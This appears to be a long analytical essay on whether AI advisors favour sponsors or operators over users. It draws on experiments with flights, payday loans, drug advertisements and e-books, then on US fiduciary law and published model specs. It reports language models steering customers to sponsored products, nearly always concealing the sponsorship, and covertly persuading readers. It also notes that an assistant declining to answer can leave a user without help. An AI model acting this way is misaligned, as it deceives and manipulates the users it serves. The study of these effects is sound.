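On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to well-off customers in 64.1 percent of trials and to poorer ones in 48.6 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to socio-economic status, but their prompts also varied the reason for the trip. The well-off customers, such as a neurosurgeon or an attorney, wanted to attend a concert or take a holiday, while the poorer ones, such as a warehouse worker, had a family emergency or trouble with a landlord. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models treating holidays and emergencies differently.

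Reasoning before answering, which developers often present as a way to get better answers, widened the gap between well-off and poorer customers. It made many models more likely to recommend an expensive ticket to customers who looked able to pay, raising the rate for that group by 17.5 percentage points. The rate for poorer customers fell by 9 points, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

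The researchers then gave the models the customer's wealth and the site's commission as numbers, and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c* − *s*)/*w* + γ*rs*

Here *s* is the price of the sponsored ticket, *c* the price of the cheaper one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The term α is the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's loss, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. The formula measures the loss as a share of wealth, so an extra $750 is 15 percent of $5,000 but less than 0.4 percent of $200,000. A model with a high β would recommend the cheaper ticket to a customer with $5,000 and the sponsored one to a customer with $200,000.

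Most models had a strong initial leaning towards the sponsor and gave some weight to the customer's loss, but the commission had no consistent effect. Paying the booking site a larger commission would apparently do little to change the models' recommendations, because most of the effect came from the instruction. Even when the customer had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one in 21.4 percent of trials on average.

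### A replication, and a request for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials, with a range from 17 to 81 percent, and the OpenAI models did so in 53 percent. All ten open-weight models favoured the sponsor more often when the customer seemed well off.

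The replication also confirmed that the customer's wealth matters more than the commission. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5's rate by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised it by about 80 points. Most of that rise came between $500 and $5,000, the range in which the customer becomes able to afford the sponsored ticket.

Maier and colleagues' first results were badly wrong because of three errors in their code. Like Wu and colleagues, they used another language model as a judge to classify the answers. They gave the judge too little space to finish, so it returned nothing, and the sponsored rate appeared to be 4.7 percent instead of about 65 percent. Their software also saved several models' answers as blanks because it looked for them in the wrong place. Finally, the judge had access to the models' private reasoning.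 When the word "sponsor" appeared there, the judge classified the model as having told the customer about the sponsorship, so the rate of concealment appeared to be 3 percent instead of about 96 percent.

The original paper's description of its method didn't specify any of these details. Someone who followed it faithfully could have reported that models ignore sponsors, or that they nearly always disclose them. Even with the code corrected, three judges scored the same 1,000 answers and got sponsored rates of 47, 65 and 71 percent. In this kind of study, a large difference between two conditions scored by the same judge is more reliable than the exact percentages, which deserve little trust.

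Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. This match is weaker support than it seems because they entered wealth into the formula on a different scale. Their α applies to a customer of middling wealth, while the original applies to a customer for whom the price difference doesn't matter.

They then tested whether customers could reduce the steering by adding a short request to their message. The most effective request was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut the sponsored rate from 46.9 to 1 percent in the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero in the OpenAI models. Instructions from the operator were less effective. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest lowered its sponsored rate from 45 to 26 percent, and Wu and colleagues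 found that a similar instruction often pushed the rate above 90 percent in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini.

The table may not account for the whole effect, because the same request also told the model to choose by price. Another request, which left out the table, told the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and asked it not to discuss sponsorship. That reduced the open-weight rate to 2.4 percent. Asking the model to drop its role and act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1 percent. A definite rule seems to protect customers from this kind of steering better than an appeal to loyalty does.

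Patients would find it harder to write such a rule. "Cheapest acceptable" doesn't specify which drugs are acceptable, which is usually what the patient wanted to know. It also doesn't specify whose costs count, and in the earlier example of two identical drugs, the cheapest version for the plan was not the cheapest for the patient. The booking assistant was also shown both flights, whereas a medical advisor could produce a neat table that omits the generic.

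In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o still promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that a comparison table would not help someone in serious financial trouble, but they tested the table request only on flights. They also counted an answer as promotion if it contained a lender's name or the words "payday loan", even in a warning. They read 30 answers, found none that were miscounted, and estimated that this rule inflated the count by less than 2 percent, but with a sample that small the true error rate could be nearly 10 percent. Even at that rate, most of the answers would have promoted a harmful loan.

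### Drug advertisements in the prompt

The experiment closest to medicine is *Ad-verse Effects* by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. It found the rise from 35 to 47.6 percent in recommendations of an advertised drug. According to Shryock, the researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, and collected 258,559 responses. In the main test, the model had to choose one of four drugs, according to a French-language summary, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026). The advertisement described its product but contained no instruction to recommend it, so these models, unlike the booking assistant, were not told to favour anyone.

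In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing a drug to choosing it every time once it was advertised. Two models did this with dapagliflozin for heart failure. But the advertisements mostly shifted choices among drugs that all suited the patient, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs. This limits the likely medical harm. It also makes the influence hard to detect, because a doctor reviewing any one answer would find a reasonable drug with a reasonable argument for it.

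Some of that argument came from the advertisement. When the models were allowed to explain their choices, answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7 percent of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4 percent in other answers. Only 29.9 percent of the answers mentioned the advertisement, from 5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change.

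The effect exceeded 20 points in all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. The airline test did not fully predict these results, since Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that favoured sponsors least in that test, at 37 percent. A developer's evidence that its model can resist one kind of commercial pressure therefore does not show that the model will resist other kinds.

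These results apply to a real advisor only if the text of an advertisement reaches the model. OpenEvidence and OpenAI both say that they keep ads separate from answers, and the results are a good reason to do so. An advisor that searches the open web might still retrieve promotional text by accident. The experiment used one advertisement and one question at a time, so it did not test the effect of follow-up questions or rival advertisements. The researchers also did not measure what anyone went on to prescribe or take.

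### What people chose, and what they noticed

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people follow slanted recommendations. They had 2,012 American e-book readers each pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, which the readers expected to receive. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

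| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

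Showing the sponsored books first made little difference in either format, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. Anyone checking a medical advisor may therefore learn less from the order in which it lists drugs than from how it describes them.

The models wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books, by an average of 67 words in the open persuasion condition, and tied those books to the reader's stated tastes. They rarely made things up. The two tactics most closely associated with selling sponsored books were adding caveats and warnings about the other books and describing those other books flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused the sales. But a medical advisor could easily do the same by listing every side effect of a generic and only the benefits of the brand.

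Only 22.3 percent of readers in the open persuasion condition reported any bias, although 80.1 percent of the products named by those who did were sponsored. The accuracy scores in the table are low mainly because readers who noticed nothing scored zero.

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the result is consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a very slight increase. The researchers also ran the unlabelled condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with different participants. The labels did not come close to undoing the persuasion, but they may have reduced it somewhat.

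The five models did not differ clearly in how well they persuaded, even though Claude Opus 4.5 had mostly sided with the customer when Wu and colleagues gave it a gentle cue. A direct instruction to persuade seems to have removed that advantage, so a model's good behaviour under mild commercial pressure is weak evidence of what an operator could make it do.

The readers may not have been much worse off. Given a choice between the book and one dollar, they kept the book about equally often in every condition, between 30.3 and 38.7 percent. After the researchers explained the experiment, that share fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions, so most readers stood by their decision. But a reader who likes a novel has mostly chosen well, whereas a patient can be happy with the wrong drug. Patients also know less about drugs than keen readers know about books, and an experiment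 with cheap e-books cannot show whether that would make them easier to persuade or more inclined to check with a doctor.

### How models lean without a sponsor

Models show strong preferences among drugs even when nobody has mentioned money, so a slanted answer doesn't always have a sponsor behind it. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by the Japanese research agency JST, describes an analysis of about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For diseases and active ingredients with several products available, the first choice was one particular product 97.5 percent of the time on average, and the models tended to prefer original brands to generics.

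Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that these choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and that following them would have raised drug spending substantially in a simulation. The title goes further than the evidence, because a brand can become as familiar through decades of ordinary use as through marketing. The extra cost would depend on the country, because some countries let pharmacists substitute a generic for the brand the model recommended.

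Models' answers also depend on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put 19 mental-health cases to 41 models, each as a clinician, a family caregiver or the patient might describe it. They gave the models no system prompt and no sponsor to serve, and collected 35,055 answers. Only the description of the case changed, whereas GPT-4 had reversed its advice on growth hormone after being told to take the insurer's side.

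The study's clearest example is lisdexamfetamine, the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models mentioned it in 92 percent of answers to clinicians, 36 percent to caregivers and 18 percent to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it every time to the clinician and never to the patient. When asked specifically about medication, the models gave much more similar answers to the three groups, with rates of 91, 83 and 79 percent. The models had the information but usually left it out when patients didn't ask about medication.

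The gap may have innocent explanations. Lisdexamfetamine is a stimulant that people can misuse, so a model may reasonably suggest that a patient first try therapy and see a doctor. Models advised consulting a professional in 95 percent of answers to patients and caregivers, compared with 66 percent of answers to clinicians. The three versions also differed in content and style, which may explain part of the gap. The clinician's version was terse and named the diagnosis, while the patient's left it out and was casual, with spelling mistakes and run-on sentences.

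Whatever its cause, the gap makes commercial influence harder to detect. A model with no insurer behind it tells clinicians about lisdexamfetamine but rarely mentions it to patients, so the same pattern in an insurer's chatbot could look like an attempt to save money even if the insurer had no influence on it.

A patient's question can also lead a model to mention weaker treatments. Flathers and colleagues had 29 of the models rate treatments as first choices for each case. Among treatments that came up in at least 5 percent of answers, 8 of 239 had a negative average rating when the question was open, compared with 136 of 777 when it asked about a particular type of treatment, such as medication or a procedure. The models usually attached conditions, for example by reserving deep brain stimulation for patients whom other treatments had failed. But an advertiser that persuades patients to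 ask about a type of treatment could get it into the conversation without any influence over the model.

However, a small study by Tan and colleagues, as reported by Wójcik and colleagues, found chatbot answers about GLP-1 drugs less commercially biased than web search results. This is consistent with the sponsorship experiments, which added commercial pressure, while Tan and colleagues compared existing sources of information. A chatbot can be better than a page of search results when it has no sponsor but worse when it is instructed to sell. The e-book experiment fits this view, since the neutral chatbot and the search page produced similar choices until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade.

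### What remains untested in medicine

In each of these experiments, the sponsor wanted to sell something, whereas a payer often wants the patient to take a cheaper drug or none at all. None of the experiments gave a model a mild instruction to save an insurer money, so the results for airlines may not carry over to payers. A model trained to be cautious might advise waiting more readily than it would recommend an expensive product, and advice to wait would sound responsible even when an insurer had prompted it.

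These experiments also don't show how a finished medical product behaves, because its instructions, sources and reviewers could reduce the underlying model's bias or add to it. ChatGPT Health has had at least one independent evaluation, published in February 2026, but it tested whether the product sent people to emergency care when they needed it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The evaluation found that the product may fail to do so in a significant number of serious cases. This failure is a more urgent danger than a preference for one suitable drug over another, but a product could pass such a test and still favour a sponsor.

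Developers have released stronger models since these studies. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and the drug-advertisement study used the model versions available in February 2026. Flathers and colleagues tested several newer models, but without a sponsor. More capable models do not reliably favour the user more. In the airline test, the more capable Claude and Gemini models favoured the customer more than their predecessors did, but in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families the larger models favoured the sponsor more.

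## What a duty of loyalty requires in medicine and could require of AI

In the experiments with airline tickets and e-books, the models sold things on a sponsor's behalf, as shop assistants do. Few people would feel betrayed by a shop assistant who pointed them to a more expensive coat, but most would by a doctor who did the same with a drug. Whether an AI advisor does wrong by favouring its operator depends partly on whether it owes its users what a doctor owes a patient.

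Lawyers call someone who owes this kind of allegiance a fiduciary. A fiduciary exercises judgment on behalf of another person, the beneficiary, over something important to them, such as their savings or health. The duty of loyalty requires putting the beneficiary's interests ahead of everyone else's, including the fiduciary's own. The duty of care requires competent, well-informed judgment, and the duty of candour requires telling beneficiaries whatever they need to know to protect themselves. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) adds a duty of good faith, which means using one's powers only for purposes that fit the relationship. Some scholars treat good faith as part of loyalty.

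A duty of loyalty is stricter than a ban on causing harm. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. The beneficiary cannot tell whether the profit affected the trustee's judgment, so the law prohibits the conflict itself.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons why the law creates such duties. One is that the beneficiary has handed over power and is vulnerable to its misuse. The other, an economic reason, is that no contract can cover everything an expert might have to decide. A patient cannot specify in advance what her doctor should do about each possible test result, because she relies on the doctor for that knowledge.

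Both reasons apply strongly in medicine. The patient is ill, may be frightened, and knows much less than the doctor. She often cannot check the advice even afterwards. If she recovers after an operation, for example, she may not know whether she would have recovered without it. According to Brennan (1991), many medical ethicists hold that "the patient comes first" and that the doctor acts as the patient's agent. US courts have enforced much less than this.

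### What the courts have required of doctors

The case that did most for patients was *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (Panelli, 1990). California's supreme court took John Moore's allegations as true to decide whether he could sue. Moore had leukaemia, and in October 1976 David Golde, his doctor at the medical centre of the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended removing his spleen. Before the operation, Golde arranged to send parts of the spleen to a research unit because he knew that Moore's cells could be commercially valuable. Over nearly seven years, Moore then travelled from Seattle several times to give samples of blood, bone marrow and sperm, believing that his health required it. Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells, which the university patented, and acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company.

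The court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any personal interest, research or financial, that is unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's judgment. It reasoned that a doctor with such an interest may be tempted, perhaps unconsciously, to order a procedure that does little for the patient, and that a reasonable patient would want to know about the interest. Moore could sue over the operation even though it had a medical purpose and improved his condition.

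However, the court let doctors continue to do research on their own patients, and it rejected Moore's claim that Golde and the others had wrongfully taken his property. In a footnote, it called "fiduciary" too broad in some respects, because here it meant only that a doctor must disclose what is material to the patient's decision. Moore won a right to this disclosure, which is only part of what a trustee owes.

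Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pegram et al. v. Herdrich* (2000) dealt with doctors who earned more when they provided less care. Cynthia Herdrich belonged to a health maintenance organization (HMO), which receives a fixed fee for each member and provides the care its contract covers. Lori Pegram, an HMO doctor, found an inflamed mass of about six by eight centimetres in Herdrich's abdomen, but made her wait eight more days for an ultrasound at the HMO's own facility more than 50 miles away. Herdrich's appendix ruptured before the ultrasound. A jury awarded her $35,000 for malpractice.

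Herdrich also challenged how the HMO paid its doctors, who owned it and shared its profits at the end of each year. She argued that the HMO was a fiduciary under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and that this arrangement broke its duty to act solely for members. The justices unanimously disagreed. They distinguished eligibility decisions, which are about whether a plan covers something, from treatment decisions, which are about how to diagnose and treat a patient. Pegram's decision to wait was both, because the HMO would have covered an immediate scan if she had judged it necessary. The Court held that such mixed decisions by an HMO's doctors are not fiduciary acts under ERISA.

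The Court was mainly worried about the consequences of ruling the other way. Every HMO gives its doctors some reason to ration care, so a strict duty of loyalty would have abolished for-profit HMOs, which Congress had promoted for 27 years. A milder duty would have added little to malpractice law, because the HMO would defend each decision on medical grounds and the judge would have to ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, as in a malpractice case.

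Karns (2000), in *Employer Sponsored Health Benefit Plans under ERISA after Pegram v. Herdrich*, replies that the cash incentives set shareholders' wealth against patients' needs, and that all such decisions are fiduciary. The Court did not deny the conflict but thought that Congress, rather than judges, should decide how much rationing to allow.

The Illinois Supreme Court used similar reasoning four months later in *Neade v. Portes* (McMorrow, 2000). Anthony Neade, who was in his late thirties, had repeated chest pain. Two colleagues of his doctor, Steven Portes, recommended an angiogram, a more specific test for blocked heart arteries than the one Neade had taken. Portes did not authorize it, and Neade died after a heart attack in September 1991. His widow alleged that an HMO gave Portes's group $75,000 a year to pay for referrals and outside tests. The group's full-time doctors kept 60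 percent of any money left over and had to cover any overspending, and nobody had told the Neades about this arrangement.

The court refused to let her sue for breach of fiduciary duty as well as negligence. Both claims concerned the same missing angiogram and death, and both required an expert to show that another doctor would have ordered the test. The court also noted that Illinois had just required health plans to describe such payments to members who asked in writing. It doubted that doctors could keep track of the incentives in every patient's plan, since a typical city doctor might have a dozen or more contracts. The jury might still hear about the fund if Portes testified, because the fund was relevant to his credibility.

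Chief Justice Harrison dissented. He argued that a jury might find that Portes had met the standard of care by relying on the earlier tests, and still find that his silence about the fund had kept Neade from getting a second opinion. He also believed that few seriously ill people would think to ask their doctor's HMO about bonuses.

For an AI advisor, Harrison's argument is stronger than the majority's. Software can instantly look up the payment terms of each member's plan, so the practical excuse largely disappears. Malpractice law also offers no remedy to a patient who gets a defensible but slanted answer. The majority relied partly on a Minnesota case in which a distributor admitted paying a doctor to prescribe Protopin, a growth hormone. The appeal court there dismissed the patients' fiduciary claim, partly because it worried that such claims would let people avoid proving actual injury.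 Patients who received a suitable drug for a corrupt reason may have no injury to prove. In tests by Omar and colleagues, drug advertisements likewise mostly moved models from one suitable drug to another.

### What ERISA requires of employer plans

ERISA sounds much stricter than the rules for doctors. Anyone with discretion over how a private employer's health plan runs must act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries", who are the covered workers and their families. They may use that discretion only to provide benefits and pay the plan's reasonable expenses. They must also be as prudent as a person familiar with such work and follow the plan's documents as far as the law allows. They do not owe these duties to the insurer's shareholders or to patients outside the plan.

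But ERISA lets the same company have other roles in which it owes members much less. The Supreme Court described these roles as different hats. An employer choosing what its plan will cover acts as an employer and may offer as little as the law allows. It could, for instance, set the 25 percent coinsurance that made the $500 drug attractive in the earlier rebate example. The administrator acts as a fiduciary when it applies the plan's rules to members. In a footnote to *Pegram*, the Court imagined a plan that paid administrators a bonus for refusing every tenth claimant. The plan's design might be lawful, but an administrator who took the bonus would struggle to show that he had thought only of the members.

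Loyalty to all of a health plan's members also differs from loyalty to one of them. In *Varity v. Howe* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that an ERISA fiduciary need not favour paying a claim over refusing it, because it has to preserve money for other claims. Benthall and Shekman describe a related duty of impartiality, under which a fiduciary may treat its beneficiaries unequally as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism affects how it balances their interests. An insurer can therefore loyally refuse a treatment that the plan excludes, but it is disloyal if it refuses a covered treatment just to raise its profit.

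*Pegram* does not excuse an ordinary insurer from its fiduciary duty when it refuses to pay for treatment recommended by a doctor who doesn't work for it. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court treated such refusals as part of a plan administrator's fiduciary work, but it also blocked patients from suing over them for damages under state law. LSU Law's *Supreme Court Rules on Suing MCOs Under ERISA* had suggested that *Pegram* might make it much easier to sue managed-care companies, but for coverage refusals this mostly did not happen. A member who wins under ERISA can usually recover the benefit the plan owed her, but not compensation for any harm to her health in the meantime.

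In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court recognized that an insurer has a conflict of interest when it both decides claims and pays them. Judges must weigh this conflict when they review an insurer's refusal to pay. The conflict counts for less if the insurer has kept its claims staff separate from its finance staff.

### Doctors as guardians of shared money

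ERISA requires administrators to consider all the members, and many people have wanted doctors to consider all of society in the same way. The physician Marcia Angell objected in *The Doctor as Double Agent* (1993) that a doctor who also saves money for a third party is working for two sides, and that patients need someone working only for them. America's *Patient No More* (2001) takes the other side, arguing that a society cannot use the old Hippocratic ethic to decide how to divide limited resources, because that ethic considers only the individual patient.

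Angell's objection is strongest where the savings do not go to other patients. A US doctor who declines to order a scan of little value may only be adding to an insurer's profit. Someone who accepts this could still want doctors to limit expensive care of little benefit, provided that the insurer's profits and the doctors' incomes are fair, doctors tell patients when they withhold something because of cost, and no doctor receives a direct bonus for withholding it. The HMOs in *Pegram* and *Neade* would have failed the last condition.

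How a payer saves money also affects the doctor's loyalty. *Cost containment*, an article on physicians' moral conflicts, distinguishes plans that directly limit medical options from plans that offer doctors financial rewards for saving money. It warns that direct limits can let economic authorities make medical judgments. But a doctor can openly oppose a limit on her patient's behalf, which is harder to do with a bonus she wants herself.

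In *Strains in the Fiduciary Metaphor* (1995), the legal scholar Marc Rodwin questioned whether "fiduciary" describes doctors well. Courts hold them to fiduciary standards only for some purposes, such as keeping confidences and obtaining informed consent, while society also expects them to serve insurers, hospitals and public health. The footnote in *Moore* supports him.

Professional codes call for both loyalty and thrift. The American Medical Association's code makes responsibility to the patient paramount, but it also requires doctors to be prudent stewards of shared resources and states that the two duties are compatible. They are compatible when a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one, and the code advises choosing the less costly option in such cases. It offers much less guidance when the expensive drug is slightly better. The Physician Charter, which American and European medical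 groups published in 2002, has the same difficulty because it commits doctors both to putting the patient's welfare first and to distributing finite resources justly.

### A member asks whether to appeal

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis gets her insurance through her employer, and the insurer both decides claims and pays them. It has refused to cover a new drug because its records do not show that she has tried methotrexate, a cheaper, older one. She did take methotrexate two years ago, under a different insurer, but stopped because it was damaging her liver. She opens the insurer's app and asks its AI assistant whether she should appeal.

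| | An answer that saves the insurer money | An answer loyal to the member |
|---|---|---|
| Why the plan refused | The drug is not preferred | The plan has no record that she tried methotrexate |
| Her chances | Approval is not guaranteed | Good, if her old records show what happened |
| What to do now | Ask her doctor about methotrexate | Ask her doctor to send the records, and appeal before the deadline |
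| If the appeal fails | No information | An independent reviewer may be able to overturn the refusal |
| The insurer's interest | No information | The insurer pays for the drug if she wins |

Everything in the middle column could be true and still mislead her through what it leaves out. The booking assistants in Wu and colleagues' experiment favoured sponsors in much the same way, by choosing what to mention and what to omit. The omissions could lose her the chance to sue as well as the drug, because courts generally require members to use the plan's own appeal first. They might also be enough to deter her from appealing, since few people appeal anyway.

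A loyal advisor would not always recommend an appeal. If she had never taken methotrexate and had no medical reason to avoid it, the advisor would tell her that an appeal would probably fail and that she could start treatment sooner by trying methotrexate. It would also refuse to help her invent a liver problem.

Existing law gives her some protection. The insurer must decide her claim as a fiduciary, and in *Varity* the Supreme Court held that an employer acting as a fiduciary had breached its duty by deceiving workers about their benefits. It would therefore be risky for the insurer to tell her falsely that she had no right to appeal. A slanted answer would be harder to challenge. Under US Labor Department guidance, advising members of their rights and options is a routine task that does not by itself make someone a fiduciary, and an insurer could argue that its assistant does nothing more.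 *Moore* does not help her either, because it concerned a doctor seeking consent to a procedure.

### Proposals for loyal software

The legal scholar Jack Balkin made the best-known proposal for extending these duties to technology companies. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argued that companies entrusted with people's personal data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers, though lighter ones. Under such duties, the insurer could not use what the woman with arthritis told the assistant against her. If she wrote that she was too tired to fight, for example, it could not use this to predict which of her claims it could safely refuse. The proposal might also cover a misleading answer, since Balkin wanted to stop companies from inviting trust and then betraying it. But he was mainly concerned with data, and the slanted answer in the table uses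 none of her personal data.

Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company cannot be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit at those users' expense. Lange notes that critics also doubt anyone could enforce such duties at scale, and fear that the fiduciary label would replace stronger measures. Benthall and Shekman answer the shareholder objection by observing that directors must already obey the law while seeking profit. A statutory duty to users would be another legal limit, and breaking it would cost shareholders money.

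Judging by health insurance, both sides seem partly right. Insurers with shareholders already owe ERISA duties to members, so the law can require one company to serve both groups. But the conflict of interest remains, and under *Glenn* a judge can consider it only after the insurer refuses a claim. If a member never appeals, a judge will probably never review her case.

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) propose that designers of a loyal assistant remove clear conflicts of interest, tell users plainly about any that remain, and let users or auditors inspect the goals it pursues. They also want the provider's revenue to depend on people using the assistant, not on what it does. By this standard, the insurer's assistant is disloyal from the start, because the insurer may have to pay for a drug depending on how the assistant answers about the appeal.

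One remedy would be for the insurer to pay an outside company a fixed fee per member to advise them on appeals. However, the insurer could replace a company whose users appealed too often, so the employer or the members would have to choose the company.

Aguirre and colleagues also suggest that software could be more loyal than a human professional because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. That is true of the software, but the insurer that configures it still has money at stake. They admit that a user's "best interest" is hard to define in law, and therefore suggest treating clear disloyalty, such as a worse decision that earns the company a kickback, separately from cases in which the user's interests are unclear. The woman's case is close to the clear kind because the assistant could help her by pointing out one missing record.

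Benthall and Shekman write for organizations that already have fiduciary duties, which makes their work the most directly relevant to an insurer. They give designers a series of questions to answer in order:

1. In what context does the system work, and what are its rules?
2. Who are its principals?
3. What are their interests, and how does the designer know?
4. If the interests conflict, how should the system combine them?
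5. Is the system aligned with those interests?
6. Is it careful enough for the context?

The insurer's answer to the second question would largely determine the rest. It could sincerely name all the plan's members as its principals and build an assistant that discouraged doubtful appeals to hold down everyone's premiums. But an appeal already has a reviewer whose job is to apply the plan's limits, so the woman's advisor does not have to protect the common pool as well, just as her lawyer does not have to act as the judge. If the insurer wants the assistant to serve the whole plan, it should not let her think the assistant is advising her alone.

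Benthall and Shekman also distinguish obeying a beneficiary's instructions from serving her best interests. They prefer the second for AI because users' instructions are always incomplete. If the woman told the assistant to file an appeal, an obedient one would send the form as it stood, while one that served her best interests would notice that the methotrexate record was missing and ask for it before filing.

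*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. It considers a shopping assistant that a platform has secretly told to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. Such an instruction can breach the duty of loyalty, and the user suffers a legal harm by not getting the full benefit of the assistant's work. An insurer's hidden instruction to discourage appeals looks much the same. But the insurer could reply that the assistant is the insurer's agent and that the woman is only a customer talking to it.

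Lange argues that a company takes on fiduciary duties when it designs a system that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it, regardless of the small print. The case is stronger if the system is built for sensitive advice, draws out personal information and is meant for long-term use. A single question about a claim might not be enough to create these duties. They would probably apply to an assistant that the insurer promotes as a personal health guide and that has remembered the woman's symptoms for a year. The duties fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the system, so the insurer would be responsible for the assistant's instructions even if another company had trained the model.

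When a conflict exists, Lange would require the company to eliminate it if possible, and otherwise to neutralize it by keeping it from shaping the advice. If the company can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. The insurer could eliminate most of the conflict by sending questions about appeals to an independent adviser. To neutralize it, the insurer could separate the assistant's designers from the staff responsible for costs, record why the designers make each change, and have outsiders review the assistant's training and testing. It would also have to stop judging the assistant by how many appeals it prevents.

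Lange thinks neutralizing is harder for commercial chatbots than for human advisers, because training often optimizes the same measure of engagement that earns the company money. An insurer has an easier task, since it doesn't have to train its assistant on appeal rates. But Lange offers these steps as standards for running a company, and they would not give the woman a right to sue.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes a simpler rule, that an assistant with a conflict of interest should disclose it and, if the conflict is serious enough, may decline to answer and explain why. He argues that the duties can fall on the companies that design and deploy an AI tool, even if the tool itself cannot owe them. He also argues that loyal design is practical, since doctors and lawyers already work under fiduciary duties. *Pegram* and *Neade* weaken that comparison, because courts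 in both cases refused to enforce such a duty against doctors whose pay rewarded them for withholding care.

Declining to answer would also suit the insurer, because a member who gets no advice may well do nothing, which saves the insurer the price of the drug. A refusal would be loyal only if the assistant also told her that she could appeal, gave her the deadline, and put her in touch with independent help, such as a Labor Department benefits adviser.

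## How an AI advisor could settle a disagreement between its principals

A duty of loyalty is easiest to apply when an advisor serves only one person. In the appeal example, the assistant could take the member's side because the insurer already had reviewers to protect the plan's money. A hospital's tool may have to serve the hospital, its doctors and its patients in a single answer, and telling it to be loyal doesn't settle whose interests come first. Someone has to choose a rule for combining those interests, and the companies that develop the models have already chosen part of one.

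### The rules developers publish

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. It lists three kinds of principal (Anthropic, operators and users), whom Claude should generally trust in that order. Claude should follow an operator's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take Claude's answer as a forecast of delays. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt when their instructions could do more harm.

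When an operator and a user want different things, Claude should usually side with the operator. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. Claude should not deceive users or withhold information in ways that damage their interests, or keep them from help they urgently need. It should also be willing to tell them what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

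Under these rules, an insurer could confine its assistant to questions about coverage, but could not make it hide a member's right to appeal. An instruction to mention only drugs on the plan's formulary is harder to classify. The insurer may want to spare members from asking about drugs it won't pay for, but a member who never hears of a better drug may be worse off. The constitution leaves Claude to judge whether the omission damages her interests, and Claude may know too little about her history to tell.

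OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it updated on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation. The first of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), operators, which OpenAI calls developers, direct their own products within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

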